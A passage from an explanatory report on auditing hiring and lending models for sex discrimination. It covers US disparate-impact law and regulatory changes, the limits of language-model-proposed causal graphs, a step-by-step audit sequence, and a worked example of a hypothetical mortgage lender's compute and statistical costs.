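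The law remains in force, but enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

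Neither the four-fifths rule nor Local Law 144 requires a causal graph, but Title VII does require a kind of causal evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel summarises a disparate-impact case in three steps:

1. The complaining party shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

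The cause in the first step is the employer's practice, not the applicant's sex. If the firm with 800 applicants stopped favouring married people but kept each department's overall hiring rate, its gender gap would fall from 14 points to 11, so this preference causes 3 points of the gap. The calculation requires the firm's hiring rule and applicant data, but not a graph of gender's effects.

The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to apply the first step strictly, requiring complaining parties to rule out external factors and the employer's other practices. It also argues that neutral measures are intentional discrimination if they are meant to alter racial balance. On that view, reweighting training data by race to raise an impact ratio could itself create legal risk. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, but an employer should get legal advice before using such weights.

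The rules for lenders have changed even more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The lawsuit that the testing firms joined (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026) appears undecided. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has interpreted to allow disparate-impact claims.

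### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model can propose causal arrows from the names and descriptions of attributes, much as a human expert would. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) describes a system that does this one pair of attributes at a time. The system scores each pair on factors that include the model's confidence and whether the system has already queried the model about that pair. It then prompts the model to judge whether the first attribute of the highest-scoring pair affects the second. If the answer is yes and the arrow wouldn't create a cycle, the system adds it to the graph.

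Asking a language model about every pair of 28 attributes in both directions takes 756 questions, or about 25 minutes at two seconds each. A breadth-first search needs only about 29 questions, because it asks which attributes have no causes and then what each attribute directly affects. PC needs at most 1.1 million tests on 28 attributes if it conditions on no more than three at a time, or about 19 minutes at a millisecond each. A language model therefore saves little computing time on a table of this size, though it could save a lot where PC needs larger conditioning sets.

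Accuracy is a bigger concern. Suppose the true graph has 60 arrows and the model answers 95% of the 756 questions correctly. It would find 57 of the real arrows but also report about 35 false ones, so more than a third of the arrows in its graph would be wrong. The rule against cycles would remove some of the false arrows, but it keeps whichever arrow came first, so an early mistake can block a correct arrow later. Good results on Adult or Compas would be weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere, because the model's training data may include published graphs for those datasets.

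A language model is safer to use only for the few questions the data can't answer. If PC leaves ten edges undirected, the model can suggest a direction for each, with a reason, and an expert can check all ten in one meeting. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about the world in general, but they still lack information about how a particular firm's loan officers made their decisions unless someone provides it.

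### A decision sequence

The following order puts the steps that need the least computation first.

| Step | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Name the decision, the sensitive attribute and the admissible attributes | Nobody will take responsibility for the list of admissible attributes |
| 2. Run the baseline | Calculate impact ratios, then train with and without reweighting | The gap in decisions barely changes, or a group has very few favourable outcomes |
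| 3. Compare within admissible groups | Compare men and women who have the same admissible values | Most groups contain only one sex, or gaps in opposite directions cancel |
| 4. Use the smallest part of the graph | Start with the direct causes of the decision, and add paths only if the question requires them | A plausible change to one arrow reverses the conclusion |
| 5. Limit time and memory | Set both limits before the first full run | Test runs predict that the full run will exceed a limit |
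| 6. Record the assumptions | List what the conclusion depends on and what the data leave out | A reviewer can't tell which assumption would change the result |

An employer that only needs to publish impact ratios can stop after calculating them in step 2. If step 3 finds no disparity, the decisions pass the independence test for the sensitive attribute, though inadmissible attributes may still influence them. A disparity in step 3 doesn't prove discrimination, because an admissible attribute may be a collider, as in College II.

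For step 6, Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a Causal Card. It records the claim, the graph or graphs behind it, the assumptions and omissions, whether the claim holds under plausible alternatives, how well supported it is, and what the organisation did in response. Each claim, rather than the whole graph, is labelled "stable", "assumption-sensitive" or "unresolved", because the same graph can support one conclusion well and another badly.

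### A mortgage lender with monthly retraining

A hypothetical US mortgage lender has 200,000 past applications, each with 28 attributes, including sex and the loan officer's decision. Every month, it retrains a model that learns from these decisions. Retraining must finish within eight hours on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

The lender wants to know whether an applicant's sex affects approval other than through income, debt, deposit size and credit history. Its lawyers and credit managers approve these four factors as admissible. Fair-lending law covers every aspect of a credit transaction, as *AgentFairBench* notes, so the lender should repeat the analysis for interest rates. The lender uses applicants' sex to audit the model but never as an input to it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends the same separation for hiring systems.

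Loan officers approved 65% of 120,000 men and 50% of 80,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.77. Suppose a model trained on reweighted data approves 63% of men and 53% of women. The ratio rises to 0.84, which would pass the four-fifths rule if that rule applied to lending. But the lender still doesn't know how much of the remaining 10-point gap comes from income and how much from something inadmissible.

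**Comparisons within groups.** Dividing each admissible attribute into five bands gives 5⁴ = 625 groups, with an average of 320 applicants each. The gap within a single group is weak evidence because its standard error is about 5.6 points, but the average gap across all the groups has a standard error of only about 0.2 points. If officers approved men 4 points more often on average, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The lender should also count the groups with statistically significant gaps. About 31 would occur by chance at the 5% level, and many more could mean that gaps in opposite directions are cancelling in the average.

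Wide bands can also create a gap, because men may have higher incomes than women in the same income band. The lender can test this by using narrower bands or a regression. If the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1, most of it came from differences in admissible attributes. With ten admissible attributes of five bands each, the comparison would be impossible because there would be 9.8 million groups.

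The lender should first train a model on only the four admissible attributes. That model is justifiably fair whatever the rest of the causal graph looks like. If it predicts almost as well as the full model, the lender doesn't need causal discovery.

If accuracy falls too far, the lender can look for the other direct causes of the officers' decisions. LD3 needs at most 131 tests for 28 attributes, which should take only minutes even with regressions instead of counts. If the tests identified part-time work as a direct cause, for example, someone would have to decide whether it is admissible, which would take the project back to step 1.

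**Time and memory.** The table assumes that one training run takes two minutes and that an independence test takes a millisecond.

| Task | How often | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the question and admissible attributes | Once, then after policy changes | Days or weeks of staff time |
| Run PC on 20 random samples, if the question needs a full graph | Once | Up to 6 hours |
| Tune the model with 25 training runs | Once | 50 minutes |
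| Calculate impact ratios, weights and gaps within groups | Monthly | Seconds |
| Train one model | Monthly | 2 minutes |
| Use the reductions method with 100 training runs, if needed | Monthly | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Compute counterfactuals for 1,000 applicants | Monthly | 17 minutes |
| Compute counterfactuals for all 200,000 applicants | Monthly | 2.3 days |

The counterfactual times use Mahajan's figure of one second per person with parallel interventions. Only the last task exceeds the eight-hour limit, and using the sample of 1,000 avoids this. Most of these tasks need little memory because the data take up only about 45 megabytes. But a kernel independence test on all the rows would need a 320-gigabyte matrix, so the lender would have to use a sample or a different test.

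If the lender learns its graph from data, it should not relearn it every month. *Shaky Structures* (2025) warns that small changes in data can produce very different graphs. In one example, the learned arrow between the number of bugs and the amount of code pointed in opposite directions for two versions of the same software. A lender that relearned its graph each month could report discrimination in March and none in April, even if its lending had not changed.

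It is better to keep the approved graph and check each month whether the new data contradict it. Testing 20 of the graph's implied independences at the 1% level would cause about one false alarm every five months. With 200,000 rows, even a difference of half a percentage point in approval rates between men and women is statistically significant, so the lender should reopen the graph only if the difference also exceeds a set minimum, such as 2 percentage points.

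If the lender adopts the four-input model, it can state in its Causal Card that sex affects the model's decisions only through the admissible attributes. That claim is stable because it follows from the list of inputs. A claim that sex had no direct effect on the loan officers' past decisions would be assumption-sensitive, because officers may have considered something that the 28 attributes don't include, such as their impression of an applicant in an interview.
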